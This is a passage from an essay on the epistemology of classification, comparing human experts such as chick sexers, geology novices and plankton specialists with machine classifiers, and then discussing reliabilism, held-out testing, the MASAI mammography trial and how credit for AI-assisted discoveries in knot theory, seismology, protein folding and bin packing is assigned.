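The success of kernel methods answers one old criticism of exemplar models, that a learner who only remembered cases could never handle new ones. It doesn't show that brains store lists of examples and add up exponentials, because very different processes can produce the same answers. It also doesn't show that people and machines notice the same features. Psychologists usually get the distances in the formula by asking people how alike things look, so the formula starts from what people already see. If Kuhn is right about Johnny, the afternoon's lessons mostly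 changed these distances.

### Novices learning rocks

Most experiments on these models have used simple artificial shapes. Nosofsky and colleagues wanted classes from a real science, and they chose rocks because few people already know much about them. They recruited 67 people and excluded nine who missed the second session from the analysis. Participants learned ten kinds of igneous rock (rock formed from molten material), including granite, basalt, obsidian and pumice, from nine training photographs of each kind. They went through all 90 photographs six times, for a total of 540 trials. On each trial, they guessed the kind of rock and were then told the right answer.

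The test included the 90 old photographs, 30 new ones and 30 doctored ones. To make each doctored photograph, the researchers rotated a training rock, lightened or darkened it and trimmed its outline. The result looked very like the original, but people could tell the two apart. On average, the doctored rocks were no closer to the middle of their class than the other new rocks were, so anyone relying on a class average should have found them just as hard to classify. People found them easier, both immediately and a week later. Apparently, remembering a particular rock helped them classify the doctored version of it.

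The researchers also fitted the models to everyone's answers and scored them on a measure that rises with poorer fit and with more adjustable numbers, so lower scores are better. On the immediate test, the exemplar model scored 39,952, a prototype model with some rote memory added scored 41,090, and the plain prototype model scored 45,304. The order was the same after a week. In earlier experiments on rocks, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel had also found that a simple exemplar model gave a good overall account of how novices learn.

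The exemplar model's one consistent error was to underestimate how well people would classify ordinary new rocks. Nosofsky and colleagues think this was probably because their list of features was incomplete. They had started with eight, such as darkness and grain size, and had already added five more, such as the presence of holes, because learners seemed to be using them. If so, people were finding useful features for themselves, which the model does not explain. This gap doesn't separate people from machines, since neural networks also learn their own features.

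A bigger limitation is that the participants were not geologists. A geologist knows that granite has large crystals because it cooled slowly underground, but the experiment did not teach participants this. Geologists also group rocks by how they formed, and rocks that formed in the same general way can look very different. *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle* reports that the three broadest classes (igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary) are "disorganized and dispersed" when judged by similarity. A learner with enough examples could still classify each new rock by matching it to a similar one, but she would not know why glassy black obsidian and speckled granite are both igneous.

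### Chick sexers

Hatcheries want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching. A professional sexer looks for about half a second at the bead, a structure the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent. The best sexers sort around a thousand chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that many of these experts claim to have no idea how they decide. They learned much as Johnny did, by sexing live birds while an expert checked their answers. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right about 97% of the time to avoid losing money.

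Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the sexers had learned. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in a set of pictures. When they compared the circled areas, they found that the male bead bulges, while the female one is flat or hollow.

They then showed 18 pictures, half of them of male chicks, to 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. One group spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for, and their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. People who took the test twice without the sheet went from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, scored 72% on the same pictures.

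The pictures came from a guide to rare and difficult types, and a sexer holding a live chick can press on the tissue to see the shape more clearly, so the result doesn't show that novices who have read for a minute would be better than professionals at the actual job. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the professionals' expected score rose to 84%, against 90% for the instructed novices. After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The two groups were probably using the same cue, although some of the agreement may come from misleading photographs, which would fool anyone judging by shape.

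The experiment only partly supports the view that experts are trained pattern recognisers. The professionals had learned from examples, and none of them recalled seeing a simple diagram during training. But a large part of what they had learned fitted on one sheet of paper. An expert who "just sees" the answer may be using a cue that somebody else can put into words, and people are often wrong about how they reach their judgements.

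But the sheet didn't capture everything. The sexers said they reached 95% accuracy in about two and a half months but needed years more to master the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar think the sexers recognise these types by matching them to remembered instances, because the simple difference in shape isn't visible. Kuhn similarly argued that a rule can replace some of what examples teach but changes the knowledge in the process.

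The sexers had a trained eye, but unlike the parrot, they also knew what would prove their judgement wrong. When they disagreed about a bird, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs.

### Specialists and machines on plankton

Many scientists also classify by eye, as astronomers long did with the spectra of stars. Dinoflagellates are single-celled plankton, and some of them make shellfish poisonous, so marine laboratories employ people to identify them under a microscope. *Automatic classification of field-collected dinoflagellates by artificial neural network* (Culverhouse et al., 1996) compared such specialists with several computer classifiers on 23 species. A team of experts had labelled more than 5,000 specimens from the sea. The researchers took 60 measurements of shape and texture from each image they used, trained the classifiers on some of the specimens and tested them on others.

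The specialists averaged 85%, and the best network, a type that computes the weighted sum of similarities described above, scored 83%. A second network design scored 66%, and two standard statistical methods scored 60% and 56%. In *Expert and machine discrimination of marine flora* (2003), Culverhouse, Williams and colleagues trained a later system on 128 images and tested it on 182 others. They again concluded that a machine could do as well as people.

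The findings about machines are long out of date, but those about people are still useful. The specialists scored 95% to 97% when choosing among two to nine species, and about ten points lower when choosing among 23. Trained staff labelling difficult dinoflagellates can be expected to agree with their own earlier labels only 67% to 83% of the time, and with one another on 43% of specimens. Those who make a particular distinction every day do better, at 84% to 95%. We would expect these results from trained pattern recognisers, whereas so much disagreement would be hard to explain if these people were applying an agreed definition to each specimen.

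In early trials, Culverhouse and colleagues noticed that the machines' results depended partly on the brand of film in the microscope's camera, and they had to choose the training data more carefully to remove the effect. Human specialists may be tired or bored, or may see the species they expect, but they know that the film has no bearing on which species they are looking at.

### What people add to pattern recognition

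Critics of this view point out that people can learn from very few examples, use theories and revise their classes. These critics say that a pattern matcher does none of these things.

The point about few examples is the weakest. Johnny needed only a handful of waterfowl, but he had already spent years looking at the world and could recognise birds in general. The networks that did about as well as adults on the Lauz and the Puns had earlier training too. The number of examples a learner needs depends heavily on what it has already learned, and the difference between people and networks here is one of degree.

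This view has more trouble explaining how people discover new classes and theories. Egg producers had a strong interest in telling male chicks from female ones, and plenty of examples. Yet according to Biederman and Shiffrar, nobody found a visible difference between young chicks of each sex until the late 1920s, when the Japanese did. Schools in the United States were training chick sexers by 1934. Training explains how the students of those schools became so good, but not how anyone discovered the difference they were taught to see. Kuhn writes that Johnny did not discover for himself that there were swans, geese and ducks. He also thinks that students can learn to apply a theory to new problems by practising, but that nobody can teach them to invent one.

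The usual reply is that these are further abilities, and that they depend on pattern recognition. Knowing how magma cools won't help a geologist who can't tell coarse grain from fine. A scientist who revises a class must first notice that some case fits it badly, which is a judgement of resemblance. Bell Burnell's discovery of the pulsar began with such a judgement. Kuhn likewise describes learned similarity as essential to scientific knowledge "in combination with" general laws and theoretical models. He doubts that much of people's knowledge relies as little on words as Johnny's did.

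The reply is convincing against the claim that pattern matching cannot produce knowledge, because that claim would rule out much of what taxonomists know. It is less convincing as evidence that people and models are alike overall. A model can recognise patterns as trained experts do but lack all the other abilities they use, as the mole classifier does. Other models may have more of these abilities, and the only way to find out is to test for each one.

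## The view that reliability is what counts

The hatcheries paid chick sexers for the birds they sexed correctly and didn't ask them to explain how they decided. Reliabilists take a similar view of justified belief. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman, who gave reliabilism its standard form in 1979, held that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight, memory and good reasoning are such processes, while guesswork and wishful thinking are not.

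On this theory, whether a belief is justified depends on how it was formed, not on what the believer could say in its defence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Arthur has good grounds for two claims that together imply a third. He believes the third only because he hopes it is true. His belief is unjustified because his good grounds had nothing to do with his forming it. Goldman didn't say exactly how often a process must be right. It can make some mistakes, but its success rate has to be well above half.

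### A radiologist and a model with the same error rate

Suppose a radiologist and a model each examine mammograms (breast X-rays) from the same 10,000 women, and each gets 200 women wrong. Only the radiologist can explain what she saw in each image. For a reliabilist, this difference doesn't matter in itself, because a doctor who accepts either one's verdicts is relying on a process that is right 98% of the time. The radiologist's explanations would matter only if they made her verdicts more accurate or helped someone catch her mistakes. On this view, a model that matches patterns without grasping reasons can still produce justified beliefs.

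But processes with the same error rate can make very different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the radiologist finds 45 of the 60 cancers and raises 185 false alarms, while the model finds 30 and raises 170. Both make 200 mistakes, but the model misses twice as many cancers. Someone who declared every woman healthy would make only 60 mistakes. Palermos (2023) complains that reliabilists have neglected separate dimensions of reliability, such as sensitivity (also called recall), which is the share of real cases that a process finds, and specificity, which is the share of healthy people it correctly clears.

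Justification also depends on which belief the doctor forms. Only 45 of the radiologist's 230 alarms are right, so an alarm justifies believing that a woman needs more tests, but not that she has cancer.

### Norman the clairvoyant

In 1980, the philosopher Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers, and he doesn't know he has one. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, so Goldman's theory seems to count it as justified. BonJour thinks this is clearly wrong, because as far as Norman can tell, the belief is no better than a hunch.

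Anyone who trusted a model that nobody had tested would be in Norman's position, however good the model was.

Some reliabilists have added a condition to the theory. Jack Lyons argues that, to be justified, a belief not based on inference must come from a system that developed through learning together with innate constraints, as eyesight does. He thinks readers imagine that Norman acquired his power suddenly, perhaps from radioactive waste. A chick sexer's trained eye would meet Lyons's condition. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes with good and bad track records, and judge Norman harshly because clairvoyance resembles processes on the bad list. This may explain people's reaction to the story, but it gives Norman no better grounds for his belief.

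For classifiers, a more useful reply is that a track record can supply the reason that Norman lacks. If he had written down a hundred of these beliefs, checked them against the newspapers and found them all correct, he would have good reason to trust the next one, even if he had no idea how his power worked. A held-out test can likewise give a model's user reason to trust its verdicts without knowing why each one is right. This reply accepts part of BonJour's point, that people should have some reason to trust a process before relying on it.

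The record has to come from an independent check. In a story by Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and eventually she concludes that the gauge is reliable. She has never checked the tank in any other way, so nothing could have counted against the gauge. Cancer screening can go wrong in the same way. If doctors followed up only the women a radiologist had flagged, no cancer the radiologist missed would appear in her record.

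### Reliability without seeing inside

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which go through far more steps than a person could check. According to their "computational reliabilism", a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, and evidence that the simulation is reliable can come from outside the computation.

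Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence. The strongest is verification and validation, or checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements. Another is robustness, or whether differently built models agree. For example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic, one that represented individual Italians and another that divided the population into geographical cells. The other two sources are how well a method has worked in the past and expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider fairly weak evidence on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

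Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods they use to check a simulation. This rules out cases like Norman's, but those reasons may need further reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the need for reasons ends.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and adds more social and scientific evidence, such as whether a model fits established knowledge and whether its results have survived public debate. He argues that accuracy alone is not enough, using the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. On about 1,850 ID photographs, it scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Durán denies that this score justifies believing that a person is a criminal.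 Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with what is known about either.

His conclusion is right, but it isn't obvious that a reliabilist can draw it. If a process gives mostly true verdicts, the lack of a theory behind it doesn't make them false, but it does remove one reason to expect the same success with photographs from elsewhere. Durán can accept this because he defines reliability as a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, not as a past record. Under that definition, scientific knowledge counts as evidence of reliability, alongside test scores.

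Computational reliabilism has several critics. Buijsman and Durán themselves note that it doesn't specify how the different kinds of evidence combine, or for what range of cases they show a model to be reliable. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises the problem of how warrant is transmitted, and argues that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. If he is right about internal features, evidence from outside the computation isn't enough to establish that a model is reliable.

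Paul Humphreys objects that one terrible mistake can destroy trust in an algorithm without noticeably changing its error rate. A face-recognition program might identify thousands of suspects correctly and then place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Durán (*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, 2025) replies that such errors occur when some indicator of reliability was missing, incorrect or inadequate, and he proposes conditions under which users should suspend or revise their trust.

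One of his examples suggests a simpler answer. The Ariane 5 rocket used guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. About 37 seconds into the new rocket's first flight, the horizontal velocity became too large for the software to store, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. This was one failure after many successes, but it would have happened again on any flight with the same trajectory. It revealed a kind of case in which the software was not reliable at all, which matters to a reliabilist. The harm a mistake would do is a separate issue, because it affects how much reliability people should demand before they act on a verdict.

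### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already accepts many treatments because of their results. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

Plausible explanations have led to serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that this theory was false. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine. He would restrict each model to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

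This is a good argument against refusing to use a model merely because nobody can explain its verdicts. But the evidence for a drug usually differs in kind from the evidence for a model. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the drug at random, so a difference in health between the patients who got it and those who didn't is good evidence that the drug caused it. A held-out test shows only that a model's verdicts match the labels on stored cases. Patients might still be no better off, because doctors might ignore the model's correct warnings or follow its mistaken ones. Doctors would need a randomised trial of the model to have the kind of evidence they have for a well-tested drug.

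### What a held-out test proves

Within its limits, a held-out test provides strong evidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a bound on how misleading the test can be. If a classifier has a fixed true accuracy and takes a test of n independent cases, then

P(measured accuracy is off by ε or more) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

To get 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

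ε = √(ln 40 ÷ 2n).

With 10,000 test cases, the margin of error is √(3.69 ÷ 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A model that scores 95% therefore has a true accuracy between about 93.6% and 96.4%, at 95% confidence. With 100 cases, the margin would be nearly 14 percentage points.

The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier works or whether anyone understands it, so it applies equally to a neural network, a rule for grading eggs and a radiologist.

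It does depend on how people run the test. The cases must be independent, so four images from each of 2,500 women provide less evidence than one image from each of 10,000. Developers must also finish building the model before they see the results. If they test 100 finished models on the same cases and keep the best, the margin grows to about 2 points. Above all, the test cases must come from the same source as the cases the model will later classify.

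Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that because of this last condition, a test score alone can't justify trust in a model. In many fields, unusual cases are so varied that even a large test set contains only some of them. Training can also produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave very differently in use. Duede is right that the score can't show which of these models to trust in new conditions, but if conditions stay the same, the bound holds for each of them.

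### Which accuracy figure counts?

Suppose a model is 95% accurate overall, but only 60% accurate on women who have had breast surgery, who make up 5% of cases. It is 96.8% accurate on everyone else. In a test of 10,000 women, it would get 200 of the 500 surgery patients wrong and 304 of the other 9,500. The overall accuracy looks excellent, and someone who saw only that figure would not know that the model does much worse on surgery patients.

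When the model gives a verdict on a woman who has had surgery, is the relevant figure 95% or 60%? Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Reliabilists face a version called the generality problem, because the process that produces a belief can be described more broadly or more narrowly. In an example by Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree outside. The process could be vision, or recognising trees in good light, and each has its own success rate. The narrowest description fits only this one belief, so its success rate is either 100% or zero, and calling the process reliable just means that the belief is true.

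James Beebe sensibly recommends that we stop narrowing the class at the broadest one that has no further divisions relevant to accuracy. Past surgery therefore matters for this model, as eye colour would if it affected accuracy. By this standard, the right figure is 60% for the woman who has had surgery and 96.8% for a woman who hasn't. The 95% figure is right for neither of them, though it is still useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

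A doctor who knows only the overall figure is in the opposite position to Norman. She has good reason to trust the process, but it is unreliable for her patient, so on Goldman's theory her belief is probably unjustified. If she later learns about the 60%, she can no longer reasonably rely on the verdict. Reliabilists call information like this a defeater.

A figure for a narrower group is more relevant but less certain. The margin is about 6 percentage points for the 500 surgery patients and would be 19 for a group of 50 within them. Reliability can also change over time. Weather forecasts, for example, are more accurate than they were twenty years ago.

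The opposite mistake is to define the process too broadly. Buijsman points out in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* that an AI system is typically reliable over a substantial local range but unreliable over all possible inputs. It would be odd to distrust a mammography model because it can't interpret a photograph of a cat. But a model that is accurate in one hospital may not be accurate in another.

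All of this applies to human experts. The plankton specialists were more accurate with a few species than with many. A radiologist might be excellent with most women but poor with those who have had surgery, or worse at the end of a long shift. She may know which cases she finds difficult and ask a colleague about them. But her hospital probably hasn't measured her accuracy on each kind of patient, whereas it can test a model on thousands of stored images at any time.

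### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial of mammography screening called MASAI provides the kind of evidence that London asks for. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, a commercial AI system gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

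The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They are an independent check of the sort that Roxanne never made, because they bring to light cancers that screening didn't find. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

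| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was not more than 20% higher than without it. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its aim, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, despite AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

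The evidence for higher sensitivity, meaning the share of all known cancers that screening found, is stronger. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers. The trial's figures imply that this was about 75 extra cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some of these women, but others may have had a cancer that would never have troubled them.

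The benefit to radiologists is clearer. Lund University reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and Gommers has said the results potentially justify using AI to relieve the pressure on them.

For a reliabilist, the process that the trial tested was the whole screening procedure, including the risk scores, the marks on the images and the radiologists. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial didn't measure the model's error rate when working alone. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the marks and how much from giving high-risk mammograms a second reader.

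*Complementarity* usually means that a human and a machine do better together than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as one more indicator of reliability within Durán's theory. MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as radiologists without it, but demonstrating complementarity would also require comparing the radiologists with AI to the model alone.

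### Neither instrument nor expert

Even if a model has performed well in tests, it is unclear what kind of trust it deserves. Duede argues that deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, fit neither the way people trust scientific instruments nor the way they trust experts.

We trust a Geiger counter because radiation physically causes it to click. People can trust such an instrument without understanding it. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone knew about pH, and it worked because litmus reacted to acids the same way every time. Duede says a network is different because its output comes from a learned mathematical function rather than a direct causal connection with the world. Simulations also depend on mathematics, but scientists know the principles behind a simulation and when those principles apply. They know the arithmetic a network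 performs, but not what general rules, if any, it implements.

Trust in experts depends on reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but the mathematician's reputation is good evidence only because other mathematicians can check the proof. Duede is willing to suppose that networks have reasons for their outputs, but argues that nobody can examine those reasons. Researchers can infer what a network was responding to by estimating how its output would change if parts of the input changed, but scientists do not assess a colleague's argument this way.

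Duede still thinks that trust in these models can be justified. He expects a new kind of justification, drawn partly from experiments on the models themselves.

His account of experts fits mathematicians much better than it fits chick sexers, whom the hatcheries trusted for their results. People can trust a well-tested model for the same reason.

The contrast with instruments is also less sharp than Duede suggests. In mammography, X-rays passing through the breast produce the image the model receives, and a fixed model can give the same output for the same image every time, much as litmus does. But it is harder to find out where the model fails than where a thermometer does. A thermometer measures one quantity, so a few tests at different temperatures are enough, whereas mammograms differ in thousands of ways and nobody can test every combination.

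## The view that discovery belongs to the whole inquiry

Scientists can learn from a model without trusting its output, as Duede argued in 2023. He doubts that people can trust deep learning models in the way they trust instruments or experts. He grants that opacity is a problem when a model's output is itself the finding, because justifying the finding would mean assessing reasons that nobody can examine. But researchers can treat the output as a hint about where to look, and establish what they find there by other means. In Reichenbach's terms, the model then belongs to the context of discovery, and its opacity doesn't affect the justification.

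If a model provides the first hint of a finding and people then prove it, it is unclear which of them made the discovery. Some philosophers attribute it to the whole inquiry.

### A network and a theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string in space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends or stretches the loop. Some invariants, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Mathematicians had suspected that the two kinds were connected but did not know precisely how.

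In the first of Duede's two cases, researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. Its predictions were correct for about 78% of held-out knots, which suggested that the signature and the invariants were connected. The researchers then measured how much the network's accuracy depended on each input. The three numbers that mattered most together fix the shape of a parallelogram that describes the geometry close to the knot. One, λ, is the length of one side, and the other two make up a complex number, μ, that gives the length and direction of the other side.

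The rest of the work was mathematics. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Here Re means the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being right-angled, and it turned out to be close to twice the signature, σ. For example, one knot with 12 crossings has a slope of about −18.6 and a signature of −8, which doubles to −16.

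The researchers first conjectured that a knot's volume sets a limit on the difference between these two numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), they tested this on specially constructed knots and found that it failed for some of them. Davies and colleagues proved that no fixed multiple of the volume could serve as the limit. They then proved that there is a constant c such that, for every knot K of the kind they studied,

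|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where inj(K) measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes at its tightest place. In practice inj(K) is rarely very small, which helps to explain why the simpler conjecture had looked right.

They proved the theorem by constructing a surface that has the knot as its edge and using an earlier result for calculating the signature from any such surface. The proof never refers to the network, so the network's mistakes on 22% of the knots don't weaken it.

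By ranking the inputs, the researchers learned which ones mattered but not what the network did with them, so the network still seems to have been opaque. One could object that the ranking was a way of interpreting the network. Duede replies that the inputs were never hidden, and that the researchers could have found the important ones by trying different combinations.

### The aftershock network

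Duede's second case needs a correction. Geophysicists can predict how quickly aftershocks die away better than they can predict where they will occur. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a neural network to predict aftershock locations. They divided the area around each past earthquake into cells. According to *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019), they labelled a cell 1 if it contained at least one aftershock and 0 if it didn't. For each cell, the network received 12 numbers calculated from the estimated change in stress there. It scored 0.85 for separating the two kinds of cell, where chance would give 0.5. The standard theory, which uses a quantity called Coulomb stress, scored 0.58.

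In Duede's account, the researchers learned from this success that the theory could be improved. They compared the network's maps with known physical quantities and found three measures of stress that explained nearly all the variation in its predictions. He writes that geophysicists had not previously considered these measures relevant. The improved theory then rested on its own evidence, and it didn't matter whether the network had represented the three measures internally.

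The measures came before the network. Meade, DeVries and colleagues (2017) had already ranked stress measures of this kind in *What Is Better Than Coulomb Failure Stress?*. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, point out that the 2017 paper reported scores of about 0.85 for the same measures. Their single artificial neuron, with two adjustable numbers, matched the network, which had 13,451. Neither model was very precise. At the cut-off the researchers used, only 5.4% of the cells each model flagged had an aftershock.

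The finding about stress has held up. Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2020), in *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?*, used 289 reconstructions of how faults had slipped and again found that simple stress measures did better than Coulomb stress. They established this by comparing the measures with the record of real aftershocks, which didn't require a deep network. The case therefore supports Duede's claim that a finding's justification can be independent of a network, but not his claim that this network led researchers to the finding, so the knots are a much better example of his view.

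### AlphaFold and Eric

But researchers often treat a model's output as the finding. Experimenters had determined the shapes of about 170,000 proteins by 2020, and by 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* describes how drug researchers design molecules to fit predicted structures from AlphaFold's database. They later test the molecules but don't normally run a separate experiment to confirm the structure.

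In 2022, the philosophers Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi argued that asking who discovered those structures wrongly assumes a single discoverer or small team. Crediting only AlphaFold would leave out the people who chose the problem and spent years building and adjusting the system. Crediting only the people would treat AlphaFold like a microscope, though its contribution was much harder to replace. Crediting both equally would hide how different their contributions were.

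Clark and Khosrowi imagine a research assistant called Eric who knows nothing about biochemistry. He follows written instructions to calculate the distances between a protein's amino acids and the angles of their chemical bonds, and uses these to work out the protein's shape. He is so quick and accurate that the project couldn't keep its pace without him. The lead researcher then decides what Eric's results mean. It seems wrong to call Eric the main discoverer, since he neither devised the method nor interpreted the results, but it also seems wrong to call him a tool. Clark and Khosrowi think we should treat AlphaFold and Eric alike.

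They conclude that the discoverer is usually a collective, which can include machines, and that its members deserve different shares of the credit. They propose six criteria for weighing a contribution:

| Criterion | Question | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How much difference did it make? | A great deal; many structures would have taken far longer to find |
| Redundancy | How easily could something else have replaced it? | Not easily; few institutions could afford the training |
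| Time and effort | How much work went into it? | A large amount of computing |
| Directness | Was it part of this finding or only general support? | Part of the finding |
| Originality | Did it add anything new? | Yes; it learned connections that people had not made |
| Leadership and independence | Did the contributor choose the question or direct the work? | No |

None of the criteria is necessary or sufficient. For example, a mechanic who keeps a particle accelerator's magnets cold may be very hard to replace, but her work isn't directly connected to any particular finding. Clark and Khosrowi suggest that AlphaFold could even deserve more credit for protein structures than Alexander Fleming does for penicillin, because at least seven scientists had noticed penicillin's effect on bacteria before he did.

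Clark and Khosrowi reject the natural objection that all of AlphaFold's credit belongs to its makers, since our parents and teachers don't get all the credit for what we achieve. AlphaFold's makers chose its learning procedure but didn't decide what it would learn.

Later systems may deserve a higher mark for leadership than AlphaFold's low one. In a more recent paper, *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi discusses systems that propose research questions. In one study, leaders of research groups rated how interesting they found 4,400 machine-generated ideas, and gave almost a quarter of them a 4 or 5 out of 5.

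However, the criteria mix the question of what a contributor deserves with the question of whether the result is true. Effort matters only to the first. A student who spends a hundred hours measuring out liquids may have earned authorship, but the same measurements would be just as good evidence if a robot had made them in an afternoon.

### Revealing and bridging gaps

Duede and Friedman allow that a single AI system can make a discovery. On their account, making a discovery means revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge. Bell Burnell revealed a gap, and the palaeontologists who found Tiktaalik bridged one. The farmers who dug up pieces of the Terracotta Army did neither, because they only happened to expose some objects. Archaeologists later showed that these objects belonged to a burial practice that accounts of the Qin dynasty would have to explain.

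Their main example of a machine discovery concerns packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. The items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next is known. One standard rule, first-fit, puts each item in the first bin with room for it. Another, best-fit, puts it in the bin where it will leave the least space.

Researchers used a language model to look for a better rule. The model had extra training on computer code but none specifically on mathematics. The researchers gave it a program without the part that scores each bin for an arriving item, and it wrote the missing code. The completed program then ran on a test sequence of items. An automatic scorer rejected programs that overfilled a bin and ranked the others by how few bins they used. In later rounds, the researchers gave the model some of the best programs so far to improve on. After about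 a million rounds, the system had produced a rule that nobody had considered before.

The new rule scores every bin with enough room. It then takes the bin that best-fit would choose, multiplies its score by the size of the item, and subtracts the fourth power of the leftover space. One unit of leftover space lowers the score by 1, but four units lower it by 256. The rule therefore tends to put an item in the tightest bin only if the item nearly fills that bin. Otherwise the item goes into a roomier one, where the remaining space is more likely to be useful.

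It is harder to explain why this system made a discovery if a calculator doesn't, since a calculator also produces results that nobody had before. Duede and Friedman answer that a calculator only speeds up work on problems that people can already solve in principle, whereas the packing system "figured out how" to bridge a gap. But people could in principle have found the packing rule too, by writing short programs and scoring each one. They couldn't have done this by hand in practice, but the same is true of many ordinary computer calculations.

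Duede and Friedman also say that AlphaFold isn't just mechanically applying known principles, because nobody knows the principles by which proteins fold. This makes discovery depend on what people know. If a biologist worked out the principles tomorrow, AlphaFold would no longer count as a discoverer, even if it produced the same new structure in the same way.

The phrase "figured out" suggests that competence matters after all. A program that typed random characters and sent them to the same automatic scorer might eventually type the same rule. It would then have bridged the same gap, but only by luck. The real system did better because it could produce promising rules far more often than chance would and improve on its earlier attempts. A calculator has an ability too, but its makers know in advance that its procedure will give the answer. The researchers had a goal and a way to score attempts,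 but no guarantee that the search would find anything better than best-fit.

So the account can distinguish the packing system from a calculator only by requiring some competence. This is much less than Bergamaschi Ganapini requires, since the system need not be aware of its own limits or have a general grasp of mathematics. The competence belongs to the language model and the scorer together. Duede and Friedman credit the rule to the language model, but without the scorer there would have been no way to tell which of the model's rules worked. Clark and Khosrowi's idea of a collective fits this case better.

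### What a classification has instead of a proof

In mathematics, a correct proof justifies its theorem whoever or whatever found it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, wrote that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Someone still has to make sure that a checked proof proves the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero. For about 38 of OpenAI's papers, the Lean code doesn't state the main result. Checking a proof also doesn't establish who deserves credit for it. Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, reports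 that two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in machine-checked proofs that OpenAI had published in August.

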